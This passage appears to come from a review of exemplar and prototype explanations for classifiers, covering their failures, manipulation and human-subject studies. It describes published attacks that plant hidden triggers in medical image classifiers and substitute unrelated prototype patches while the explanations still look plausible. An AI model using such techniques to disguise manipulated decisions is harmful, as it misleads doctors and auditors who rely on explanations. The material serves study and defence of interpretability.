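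Yang, Jain and Wallace removed between 50 and 3,000 movie reviews from the training data, choosing them either by similarity to the test review or by estimated influence on the prediction for that review. Removing the reviews chosen by influence changed the predicted probabilities more. A sender who sees only the messages most like hers may therefore not see the messages whose removal would have changed the decision.

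## Can exemplars mislead even when the decisions agree?

A person who sees two similar cases side by side usually assumes that whatever makes them look alike also led the classifier to its label. This assumption can be wrong even if the classifier did look up the exemplar and the label is correct.

### A cow in a meadow

Suppose a network turns each animal photograph into an embedding of two numbers. The first measures the background, from 0 for bare sand to 10 for thick grass, and the second measures the animal's body, from 0 for a camel's to 4 for a cow's. The network learned both from training photographs in which nearly all the cows stood in meadows and nearly all the camels in deserts. A 1-NN rule stores one cow at (9, 4) and one camel at (1, 0).

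| New photograph | Embedding | Distance to the stored cow | Distance to the stored camel | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow | (10, 4) | 1.0 | 9.8 | cow |
| Camel in a desert | (0, 0) | 9.8 | 1.0 | camel |
| Cow on a beach | (1, 4) | 8.0 | 4.0 | camel |
| Camel in a meadow | (9, 0) | 4.0 | 8.0 | cow |

The rule classifies the cow in the meadow mostly by the grass. The squared distance from the new photograph to the stored camel is 97, and the background contributes 81 of that. The rule therefore labels a cow on a beach as a camel. But the explanation shown for the meadow photograph is the stored cow, so the viewer sees two cows and concludes that the rule recognised the animal.

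The tests described so far would not reveal this misunderstanding. Recomputing the label from the two exemplars gives the same answer, so the decision claim is true, and removing the stored cow changes the label. If only 1% of the test photographs have an unusual background, the rule is about 99% accurate, and another network that also relies on grass would almost always give the same label. The misunderstanding is about why the two cows count as close, which neither the label nor the exemplar shows.

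### Similar to a network, similar to a person

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from networks that compare parts of images. The best known is ProtoPNet. It computes an embedding for each region of an image and compares these with stored prototypes, which are embeddings of small patches of training images. It scores each class by adding up the best match for each prototype, using learned weights. *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced the network, reported that the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the head of an albatross.

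In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether image patches that ProtoPNet rates as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. They trained three versions of the network to recognise 200 bird species. In one experiment, they took a correctly classified photograph in which the network had matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. After they added noise too faint for people to notice, the network matched the same prototype even more strongly to the bird's stomach. The network still classified all the altered photographs correctly, so anyone who checked only the classifications would have missed the change.

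The other experiment more closely resembles the example of the cow in the meadow. The researchers applied JPEG compression, which leaves faint marks in an image, to the training photographs of half the species. When they then tested the network on uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell, although people could hardly see a difference. The network had partly learned to recognise the compression marks, but its explanations still highlighted beaks and wings.

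In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people judged 1,984 pairs of a prototype and the image region that a network had matched to it. They considered the two conceptually close in only 43% of cases for the best method and 40% for ProtoPNet. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review, reproduces an example in which a related network gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993, out of a maximum of 1, to prototypes that may look quite unlike the bird in the photograph. The review describes the gap between the network's similarity scores and visual similarity as unresolved.

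Researchers can run a similar test on whole images by comparing rankings. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), participants arranged pairs of faces from "same person" to most dissimilar, and the researchers calculated how well each model's order matched each participant's. *Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark for embeddings, uses a simpler task in which people judge the relative similarity of two pairs.

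A high overall score on such a test can still hide an important mistake. Suppose people rank the four animal photographs by their similarity to the stored cow and put the cow in the meadow first, followed by the cow on the beach, the camel in the meadow and the camel in the desert. The network's distances give the same order, except that the camel in the meadow comes before the cow on the beach. The Spearman correlation is still 0.8, even though this swap shows that the network relies on grass.

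### Explanations that someone has manipulated

The mismatches so far arose by accident or in a researcher's test of a single image, but someone who controls a model's training can also create them deliberately. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the stored patches of a bird classifier called ProtoViT with patches from photographs of cars, choosing the closest matches and then adjusting the network to fit. The table shows how accurately the altered classifier recognised birds, in per cent, with three underlying networks.

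| Underlying network | Patches from bird photographs | Patches from car photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.7 |

With the two stronger networks, the classifier lost only about two percentage points. In one correct prediction, the most important match was between a bird's eye and a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Blue birds often matched blue car parts. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people tend to find a reason why two patches belong together once a model shows them as a match. This tendency, which they call visual confirmation bias, could hide the same problem in a classifier whose patches do come from birds.

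In the experiment, the DeiT-Small version had 2,000 stored patches, and its final layer could give each of them any weight. Similarities to many fixed points can locate an embedding well whatever those points depict, much as distances to enough landmarks locate a house. The patches may therefore help locate an image's embedding without being reasons that a person would recognise, so the experiment doesn't show that the classifier represents birds as similar to cars.

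Baniecki and Biecek also tested hidden triggers in networks that classify photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones. They trained the networks so that a small mark in the corner of an image would change the label. The explanation stayed nearly the same as for the unmarked image in one version of the attack, and changed to point away from the mark in another. About 85% of the marked images got a different label, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about five percentage points. A doctor who looked only at the prototypes could have thought the new label was well supported.

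### From image parts to whole training cases

Some of these findings apply only to learned image parts. Matching a head to a stomach is a mistake about location, and an explanation that shows a whole training photograph doesn't specify a location. The figures of 43% and 40% also describe patches. Whole photographs from the same class will probably look alike more often, but this doesn't make them safer as explanations, because a viewer who sees two similar cows has no reason to suspect that the network compared the grass.

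Replacing the stored cases with unrelated ones would be easier to notice if the explanation showed whole cases. Few people would accept a complete photograph of a car as the reason for calling something an albatross. Baniecki and Biecek note that small patches make the substitution hard to discover.

The JPEG result is also a concern for k-NN on a network's embeddings, because compression marks, backgrounds and camera types can affect the embedding of a whole image as easily as that of a patch. Similarly, if most of the messages that moderators labelled harmful came from one forum, a text filter may treat that forum's signature line as a sign of harm and retrieve other messages that contain it.

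A hidden trigger in the network could still mislead users when k-NN makes the decision and the operator shows every case that voted. An attacker can't change the label without changing the displayed cases, because the label follows from them. But a manipulated network could map an image containing the trigger close to cases of the wrong class. The explanation would then show real, correctly labelled cases that appear to support a false result.

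### Similarities that are enough to fix the decision

Part-based networks have a further problem, because they usually display only the strongest matches. Soria and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
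| Emperor's beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's crest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Each class's score is a weighted sum of the similarities. Image 1 scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, while image 2 scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. If the network displays only its strongest match, both images get the same explanation, a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8, even though image 2 is classified as an emperor.

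Soria and colleagues propose abductive latent explanations as a remedy. Such an explanation lists enough similarities to guarantee the label, so that no image with those similarities could get a different one. The simplest way to build it is as follows:

1. List the strongest match. Every other similarity must then lie between zero and that value.
2. Within those limits, give the unlisted prototypes the values that would most help a rival class.
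3. If the predicted class still wins against every rival, stop. Otherwise, add the next strongest match to the list and return to step 2.

If the explanation for image 1 lists only the royal beak, the other similarities could be as high as 8. If the two emperor prototypes and the shared one all had that value and the crest had 0, emperor would win by 216 to 120. The next strongest match is the emperor's neck patch, at 3. With that match also listed, no unlisted similarity can exceed 3, so royal is guaranteed to win, by 95 to 81 in the worst case. The neck patch is evidence for emperor, but it belongs in the explanation because it limits how strong the remaining evidence can be.

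Other versions of the method use geometry to set tighter limits. If a region's embedding is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the embedding must be at a distance between 4 and 6 from the second.

The guaranteed explanations are often long. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on several image collections and found these average numbers of matches with the simple method:

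| Images | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

The average list length was below ten, the number of matches that such networks might typically display, only for handwritten digits. Wrong predictions needed longer lists, so the length of an explanation may help identify doubtful decisions.

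Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. On the bird photographs, explanations averaged 314 matches for ProtoPNet and 18 for PIP-Net, whose final layer has few non-zero weights. Each explanation took about a second to compute. The geometric versions were far slower. One averaged about 40 minutes per bird photograph with ProtoPNet, and four combinations of network and method exceeded the time limit. Even 18 matches is twice the upper end of Rudin's range for how many things people can handle at once.

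For whole training cases, an ordinary k-NN rule provides this guarantee with almost no extra work, because the labels of the k neighbours determine the result. The method would be more useful for NN-kNN, whose label depends on many more cases than the two it displays. But even with these guarantees, a viewer can't tell which features produced a similarity of 8. The classifier of cows and camels could give a sufficient explanation even if it were matching grass rather than animals.

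### Showing which features made two cases close

#### The mask in Alike Parts

When the data are tables with named columns, an operator can highlight the columns that mattered. This was the main purpose of the *Alike Parts* method, in which Karolczak and Stefanowski compare an input with its closest exemplar:

1. Estimate how important each feature was to the target classifier's prediction for the input, and do the same for the exemplar.
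2. Multiply the two importance scores for each feature, usually after rescaling them. The product is large only if the feature was important in both cases.
3. Highlight the features whose product is above the average. Alternatively, highlight a fixed number with the largest products.

Their example compares two apples, described by seven features. The products are 0.51 for ripeness, 0.27 for sweetness, 0.18 for size, 0.02 for weight and 0 for crunchiness, juiciness and acidity. The average is 0.14, so the mask highlights ripeness, sweetness and size. (The products don't follow from the scores printed above them in the paper, so the example illustrates only the last step.)

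If the animal photographs had columns for background and body, a mask like this should highlight the background and correct the viewer's mistake. But it could introduce a different mistake, because the rescaling squares each score and so removes its sign. A feature that counted for the label with one apple and against it with the other could then appear to be shared.

The other features have to stay in the data even if the display de-emphasizes them. Karolczak and Stefanowski point out that deleting them could send the exemplar to different leaves of the forest's trees and even change its predicted class. The mask therefore draws attention to three features, but the comparison still uses the rest. Whether the mask improves understanding is untested.

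#### Features that guarantee a k-NN label

In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) argue that showing the neighbours is impractical when each case has hundreds of features and the reader can't tell which of them matter. They study two alternatives. A sufficient reason is a set of the input's features whose values guarantee its label, whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual is an input with a different label, preferably as close as possible to the original.

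The cow in the meadow shows what a sufficient reason can reveal. With the two stored photographs, 1-NN chooses "cow" whenever

2 × background + body > 12

The new photograph has a background of 10, which makes the left side at least 20. If the body can only range from 0 to 4, the background alone is a sufficient reason for the decision. The body alone is not, because a cow's body with a background of 0 gives only 4. A viewer who learned this would know that the decision did not depend on the animal.

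Barceló and colleagues give a counterfactual example using 1-NN on black-and-white images of the digits 4 and 9. Changing 13 of the 784 pixels in one image of a 4 changes its nearest neighbour from a 4 to a 9. Those 13 pixels show what the decision depended on much more precisely than the original neighbour does.

How hard such explanations are to compute depends on how the distance between cases is measured. City-block distance adds up the differences between two cases feature by feature. In the table, "feasible" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

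| Features and distance | Smallest sufficient reason | Sufficient reason with nothing to spare | Closest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, straight-line | NP-hard | feasible for a fixed k | feasible for a fixed k |
| Numbers, city-block | NP-hard | feasible for k = 1, intractable for k of 3 or more | NP-hard |
| Yes or no, number of differences | NP-hard | feasible for k = 1, intractable for k of 3 or more | NP-hard |

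A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any one feature would break the guarantee. A minimal reason isn't necessarily the smallest, because a different combination might have fewer features. These results describe the worst case, but in experiments with k = 1, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations for data with hundreds of features and thousands of cases in under two minutes. A small exemplar set should make this easier, since the program has fewer stored cases to consider.

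#### Rewriting k-NN as a neural network

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, take a faster route. They rewrite k-NN with two classes as a small neural network that makes exactly the same decisions. Its first layer has one unit for each pair of stored cases with different labels. For an input x and stored cases u and v, with midpoint m, the unit computes

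z = 2 (x − m) · (u − v)

which is positive if x is closer to u and negative if it is closer to v. Two further layers combine the results for all the pairs into a single number whose sign gives the label. For 1-NN, they find the closest case in each class and compare the two. A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation then works backwards through the layers and divides the output between the input's features.

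With one cow and one camel, the network has a single unit. For the cow in the meadow, z is 96, with 80 from the background and 16 from the body, so five-sixths of the evidence for "cow" comes from the background. For the cow on the beach, the body still contributes 16, but the background contributes −64, so z is −48 and the network labels the image "camel".

The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the original classifier twice. Bley and colleagues report that the method identified important features more accurately than general-purpose methods across a broad range of data sets. The rewritten network's decisions are exact, but dividing them between features relies on a local approximation and on a setting that determines which reference input the method compares with x. The figures above use the midpoint. With an input of all zeros as the reference, the cow on the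 beach would get contributions of 16 from the background and 32 from the body, both in favour of "cow", although its label is "camel". Bley and colleagues found that intermediate settings worked best.

All these methods need features that a person can understand. If a filter runs k-NN on embeddings with hundreds of numbers, telling a blocked sender that the 317th number was decisive will not help her. Someone would have to trace that number back to the words of her message, which means explaining the neural network that produced the embedding.

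### Choosing a flattering set

A presenter can also mislead people by choosing among equally accurate exemplar sets. Pruning may leave a million pairs that label the training data equally well, and a single decision can have thousands of smallest flip sets. An operator can try many of them and publish the one that makes the filter look most reasonable, while still reporting its accuracy truthfully.

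Suppose 200 harmful training messages are interchangeable as exemplars, and 40 of them are in a regional dialect that the filter tends to block too readily. If the operator picks five exemplars at random, there is a 32% chance that none are in the dialect. If the operator draws ten such sets and publishes whichever looks best, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten contains no dialect messages. Readers could not tell from the published set that the operator had drawn nine others.

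The choice of method can have a similar effect without bad intent. In Karolczak and Stefanowski's diabetes example, their original selection method paired a patient with an exemplar that shared one important feature, glucose. With the modified method, the closest exemplar was a different patient, and the mask also highlighted age and a score for family history. A developer who wanted the model to appear medically sensible would have reason to prefer the modified method, even if both sets of exemplars imitated the model equally well.

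Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review a related practice called fairwashing, in which someone builds a stand-in model that looks fair to an auditor who relies on explanations. They argue that no method that explains a model only from its outputs can certify that the model applies the same criteria to different groups. An exemplar surrogate has the same limitation, because it can match a model's labels without showing how the model treats a particular group.

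### Groups that the exemplars leave out

A small set can omit a minority even if nobody tries to hide it. Selection methods that favour common classes also favour large groups within a class. Suppose a filter has 1,000 harmful training messages, of which 950 fall into five clusters of 190 and the other 50, written in a dialect, form a sixth. Bien and Tibshirani's greedy method would choose an exemplar for each large cluster, with a gain of about 190 each, before choosing one for the dialect, with a gain of about 50. An operator with room for five exemplars would cover 95% of the harmful messages but none of those in the dialect.

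Selecting exemplars separately for each class doesn't prevent this, because the dialect messages belong to the same class as the others. MMD-critic might include them, but possibly as criticisms. Readers would then see a minority's ordinary way of writing presented as an exception.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with exemplar sets. Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2020 study which found that explanation quality was systematically lower for demographic minorities, but that finding does not show which training cases a selection method leaves out. The arithmetic still gives good reason to expect the problem. An operator can measure it by counting the exemplars from each group and calculating the surrogate's fidelity for each group, since high overall fidelity can hide frequent disagreements about a small group, just as it can with rare labels.

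If a platform knows which group each case belongs to, its selection method can reserve places among the exemplars for every group. Platforms often don't have that information, but they can still look for training cases unusually far from every exemplar and ask a person to check whether those cases have something in common.

### Checks on the selection and the similarity

Fixing the selection rule before looking at any exemplars makes it harder for the operator to try ten versions of the set and publish only one. The rule should specify the distance measure, the network layer, the number of exemplars, the order of the data and the random seed, so that an auditor who has the training data can rerun it and confirm that it produces the published set. A rule fixed in advance can still produce an unrepresentative set.

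The operator should also repeat the selection with other data orders and on random samples of the training data, and publish how often each exemplar appears. If Gates's rule runs through the six cases on the line in random order, it keeps A3 in only a third of the runs, because A1 and A2 can replace it. A reader who sees "chosen in 33% of runs" beside an exemplar will know not to give its details much weight. An exemplar that appears in nearly every run deserves more attention, though a stable selection can still leave out the same minority every time.

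Neither check shows what the similarity consists of. To find out, the operator needs unusual inputs that distinguish the explanation a viewer would assume from other likely ones, such as photographs of cows on beaches and camels in meadows for the animal classifier. For a message filter, the operator could change a message's signature line and keep the rest, or replace the insult and keep the signature. If the closest exemplar changes with the signature but not with the insult, the viewer is wrong to assume that the insult made the messages similar. An even simpler test is to save a photograph again with different compression. The picture looks the same, so its closest exemplar should not change.

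An operator can also display the distance to the closest exemplar, since a 1-NN rule always finds one, however poor the match. The cow on the beach is 4.0 away from its closest exemplar, whereas the typical photographs are 1.0 away from theirs, so a warning about unusually large distances would have caught this mistake. The warning needs to be tested separately, because embeddings can make very strange inputs look familiar. When Baniecki and Biecek gave bird photographs to the networks they had trained on skin lesions and X-rays, a built-in check for unfamiliar images accepted about 65% of them.

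## Do people understand a classifier better after seeing its exemplars?

Seeing exemplars sometimes helps people understand a classifier, but the measured gains are small. In several experiments, people predicted a classifier's decisions a little better after seeing related cases. In others, many people believed a wrong decision because it was shown with a plausible case. The results depend heavily on what the researchers measured, since a person can like an explanation, or even make better decisions with it, without understanding the classifier.

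### Four outcomes

Suppose a platform's moderators work with a filter that shows three training messages beside each of its decisions. A researcher could measure:

- whether the moderators find the explanation convincing
- whether they can predict what the filter will do with the next message
- whether they notice when the filter is wrong
- whether a moderator and the filter together make more correct decisions

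Only tasks in which moderators predict the filter's decisions or detect its errors test whether they understand it. A moderator may like three well-chosen messages even if the filter's decisions depended on a signature line. Joint accuracy can also rise without any understanding, since a moderator who is right 80% of the time gains ten points by accepting every decision of a filter that is right 90% of the time. But she can't predict the filter's decisions without knowing where it departs from the correct answer, or catch its mistakes without some idea of when not to trust it.

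People can predict a classifier's labels, or spot its mistakes, without understanding it. If a filter is right on 90% of the test messages, a moderator who knows the correct labels can predict its output 90% of the time by assuming it is always right. She can also reject its wrong labels without seeing any explanation. A good experiment therefore includes many cases that the classifier gets wrong, and compares the results with those of people who saw no exemplars.

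### Liking an explanation

People tend to like examples. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people generally found similar cases more convincing than other kinds of explanation. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, cite another study in which people consistently preferred examples to scores for individual features, whether the data were images, text or audio.

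*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared people's ratings of their own understanding with their performance. Its 19 experiments, with 950 participants recruited online, tested four ways of explaining image classifiers, including ProtoPNet and the related ProtoTree, which compares an image with one stored patch at each step of a decision tree. On average, participants rated their understanding at 3.7 out of 5 after reading about a method, 3.8 after using it, and 3.5 after seeing their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

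Participants still wanted the explanations. They would have switched to a classifier without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses, such as driving.

The pilot study of MMD-critic, a method that shows typical cases together with poorly represented ones, examined people's understanding of the data. People can understand the data without knowing how any classifier behaves, so the study does not answer the question either.

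### Predicting the classifier's decisions

Hase and Bansal (2020) designed two prediction tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and then predicted its output on new inputs. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the model's output on an edited version of that input. Participants took each test first without explanations and then with them. The model was wrong on half of the test items, so guessing the true label did not help.

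Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 undergraduates who had some training in computer science or statistics. The model predicted either whether a short movie review was positive or whether a person in census records earned more than $50,000. One kind of explanation came from a prototype model, which gives an input the class of its closest prototype. Participants saw that prototype and up to six scores for the features that made it similar to the input.

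Prototype explanations raised participants' accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 18. Accuracy on new inputs fell by 2.6 points, well within the margin of error. The gain is weak evidence for exemplars because only two of Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons between methods and tests were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Practice may also have contributed to the gain, because participants answered the same items twice. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them. They rated a combination of four methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions.

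In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested whole images. They asked 149 online participants to predict whether a classifier would label each of 60 photographs as related to baseball, and told them the classifier's answer after each one. For the last 40 photographs, one group also saw the four images closest to each photograph on a map of the network's features. On the final 20, this group predicted an average of 14.3 decisions correctly, compared with 12.8 for the group that didn't see the closest images.

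The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in each block. Someone who ignored the neighbours and always predicted that the classifier would be right would have scored 14, almost as many as the group that saw the neighbours.

The participants seem to have treated the neighbours as votes. They did better than the other group when most of the neighbours belonged to the class the classifier predicted, and worse when few did. This strategy would work perfectly for a k-NN classifier if every voting neighbour were shown, but this classifier was a random forest that did not use the neighbours to make its predictions. Even for a k-NN classifier, having people predict a label while they can see all the voting neighbours tests only their ability to count votes. A better test of understanding would be to have them predict the label of a new input without seeing its neighbours.

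The neighbours also affected how people judged the photographs themselves. Participants who saw no neighbours correctly judged whether a photograph was about baseball 98% of the time. Those who saw neighbours scored 99% before seeing them, then 92% and 93% in the two blocks that included them. A moderator who sees three harmful messages beside a harmless one might likewise read the harmless one as harmful.

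Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, studied why people mispredict classifiers. Participants predicted which of two labels the network ResNet-50 had given each image. The network had mislabeled two-thirds of the images. People without explanations mostly assumed that it would classify images as they did. They predicted 85% of its correct labels but only 33% of its mistakes. A second group, who saw two training images from each class with maps of the regions that influenced the network's classification, predicted 79% of the correct labels and 44% of the mistakes.

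This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the images, because the second group also had the maps. Yang, Vong and colleagues chose images that would lead a simulated learner to the network's label for the image in question, so the display could reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal's forward test avoids this problem by using different inputs for the explanations and the predictions.

One way to compare these results is the measure from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which divides the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

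normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value means that they made predictions worse. Applied to the three experiments, it gives:

| Experiment | Explanation | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal, edited inputs | closest prototype and feature scores | 63.1 | 72.7 | 0.26 |
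| Hase and Bansal, new inputs | closest prototype and feature scores | 69.7 | 67.1 | −0.09 |
| Glasgow and colleagues, final block | four neighbours | 64.0 | 71.5 | 0.21 |
| Yang, Vong and colleagues | four chosen images and maps | 49.8 | 55.0 | 0.10 |

The best of these explanations closed only about a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction. The gain for the baseball photographs drops from 0.21 to 0.05 if the baseline is a person who always expects the classifier to be correct.

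Human experiments are expensive, and researchers increasingly use language models in place of the participants. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used such simulated participants to study 18 language models that explained their own answers in words. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that simulated participants can bypass the explanation. If they predict well without using it, their scores do not measure how much it would help a person.

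### Noticing errors

In one of the HIVE tasks, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73% of the correct predictions and 54% of the wrong ones. If a ProtoPNet classifier made 1,000 predictions and 100 were wrong, a user who judged at those rates would believe about 660 correct predictions and 54 wrong ones. About 7.5% of the predictions she believed would be wrong, compared with 10% of all the predictions, so her judgement would lower the error rate only modestly.

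In another task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with an explanation but no class name, and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. The classifier had labelled all the images in these two experiments correctly.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which tend to be unreliable. HIVE also hides the similarity scores and groups the prototypes by class, so participants do not follow the steps many of these networks use to classify an image. The results may therefore underestimate how much a fuller display could help people, though it would also be harder to read.

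Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whole training images as explanations. They showed 320 non-experts an image with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw the three closest training images from the predicted class. The network was wrong on two-thirds of the images, and half of these errors occurred because the researchers had added faint noise to fool it.

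| Images | Confidence only (%) | Confidence and three neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 everyday and natural classes) | 72.4 | 76.1 |
| Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 61.7 | 57.2 |

Exemplars reveal a mistake only if the viewer can see a difference between the classes, so the neighbours helped people with everyday images but misled them with dogs. In one ImageNet example, the network had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The three lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so a viewer could see the mistake. With dogs, the network often confused two breeds that look almost identical to most people, and the neighbours seemed to confirm the wrong label.

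The harm was greatest on the dog images that contained the noise. On these images, any explanation tended to make people agree with the network's mistakes, and people who had only the confidence score did best.

Exemplars may work better when people can also see how the classifier labelled them. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), examples supported appropriate reliance better than feature scores did. They were a particularly strong sign that the AI might be wrong when it had mislabelled both of the examples shown. A filter could provide the same sign by printing the filter's label and the moderators' label under each exemplar. If an operator shows only exemplars that the filter classified correctly, people lose this warning.

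These figures come from older classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues used ResNet-34, which labelled 73% of ImageNet images correctly. A more accurate classifier makes fewer obvious mistakes, such as labelling a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and its remaining errors may be mostly between similar classes, such as two dog breeds. If so, exemplars would now expose a smaller share of the errors, but we cannot confirm this from the old experiments.

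### Making decisions together

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how well people and the network would do together on ordinary images, where most of the network's labels are right. They weighted each kind of image by how often it occurs and left out the images with added noise. For comparison, they had a program accept a label whenever the network's confidence was above a fixed threshold.

On ImageNet, the program made the right choice 80.8% of the time. People shown only confidence scores did so 84.8% of the time, and people shown neighbours (the closest images) scored about four points higher. Everyone had already seen a definition of the predicted class and three random images from it, so the extra gain came from seeing the closest images. On dogs, people shown neighbours reached 82.9%, slightly better than the program's 81.1%, while people shown only confidence scores did worse than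 the program.

The same three neighbours therefore reduced accuracy on dogs when most labels were wrong, and increased it when most were right. One likely reason is that people who see explanations tend to accept more labels, as Nguyen and colleagues observed. Accepting more labels is a good policy when the network is usually right, even if the user doesn't understand it. Researchers could mistake this habit for understanding if their platform measured only joint accuracy.

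The accuracy of people working with a classifier should be compared with that of the classifier alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that in earlier studies, explanations brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) tests a more practical arrangement, in which the program's most confident labels are accepted automatically and people judge only the rest.

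People can also study exemplars before they make any decisions. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposes training people on selected cases so they learn when to rely on the classifier. It models the learner as following a kind of nearest-neighbour rule, applying the lesson of each case to similar ones. A moderator trained this way would not need to read new exemplars beside every message.

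### The heart-trace study

A recent experiment shows that the answer depends heavily on which outcome researchers measure. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that classifies electrocardiograms, or traces of the heart's electrical activity. The network first learns common patterns from unlabelled traces. It then matches these patterns to diagnoses and replaces each pattern with the closest one from a real, labelled trace. The researchers compared it with a network that learned its patterns directly from the diagnoses.

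Seven final-year medical students judged 20 test traces covering four diagnoses, without knowing which network had supplied each exemplar. They rated whether each exemplar was a good example of the diagnosis and whether it was a convincing match for the test trace.

| Share of ratings that were "good" (%) | ProtoSSL | Comparison network | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar as an example of the diagnosis | 91.4 | 66.4 | 25.0 (14.3 to 35.7) |
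| Exemplar as a match for the test trace | 82.9 | 67.9 | 15.0 (5.0 to 25.0) |

Both differences have a p-value of 0.0156 (2/2⁷), the smallest the test can produce with seven people. This value occurs only when all seven differ in the same direction, so every student rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions. The agreement is impressive, but seven students from one stage of training are a narrow group.

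The comparison network was more accurate than the version of ProtoSSL in the study, scoring 0.900 against 0.881 on the full set of 71 diagnostic labels. The score is the average chance that a trace with a given diagnosis ranks above one without it. Song and colleagues suggest that training directly on the diagnoses may favour patterns that help classification but that people find less clear as examples. Selection methods involve a similar trade-off between border cases and central ones.

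The students saw only traces that both networks had diagnosed correctly. This makes the comparison of the exemplars fair, but it doesn't show whether the students would have noticed a wrong diagnosis. A textbook example of the wrong disease might make a mistake more believable, so the exemplars the students preferred could also be more dangerous.

Results on correct predictions can be a poor guide to results on wrong ones. In HIVE, people who used GradCAM, a method that highlights important regions of an image, picked the right answer out of four for 71% of the bird photographs that the network had classified correctly. They did so for only 26% of the photographs it had misclassified, about the same as guessing. To test whether exemplars help students detect errors, Song and colleagues would need to include misdiagnosed traces, ask the students to accept or reject each diagnosis, and compare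 their answers with those of students who saw no exemplars.

### How many exemplars people can use

Participants in the experiments with whole images saw three or four cases at a time, and those in Hase and Bansal's study saw one prototype. The researchers chose these numbers in advance and did not test whether two or eight would have worked better. The familiar limit of seven items, plus or minus two, describes working memory, not the number of exemplars a person can learn from. Karolczak and Stefanowski call for experiments on how the size of an explanation affects people's performance and response time.

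HIVE suggests that the difficulty starts with the complexity of the explanations. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one bird contains ten patches, their source images, ten maps of the matching regions, and a score and a weight for each match. After pilot studies, Kim, Meister and colleagues removed most of this and showed mainly the matching patches. The ProtoTree model had 511 decision points and took up to ten steps to reach a label, which overwhelmed the pilot participants, so the main study asked participants to make only the last two decisions. Participants therefore judged much simpler explanations than the classifiers provide. Even so, the ProtoPNet sessions lasted 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as those with highlighted regions.

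The kind of case matters as much as the number. People take in a photograph at a glance, so they can look at three neighbours quickly. Three messages of 500 words each would take about six minutes to read at 250 words a minute, far too long for a moderator who handles hundreds of messages a day. In a table with 500 columns, comparing one input with three exemplars means reading 2,000 values. Karolczak and Stefanowski note that people have to read such a row value by value, because they cannot take it in as a whole, as they can an image.

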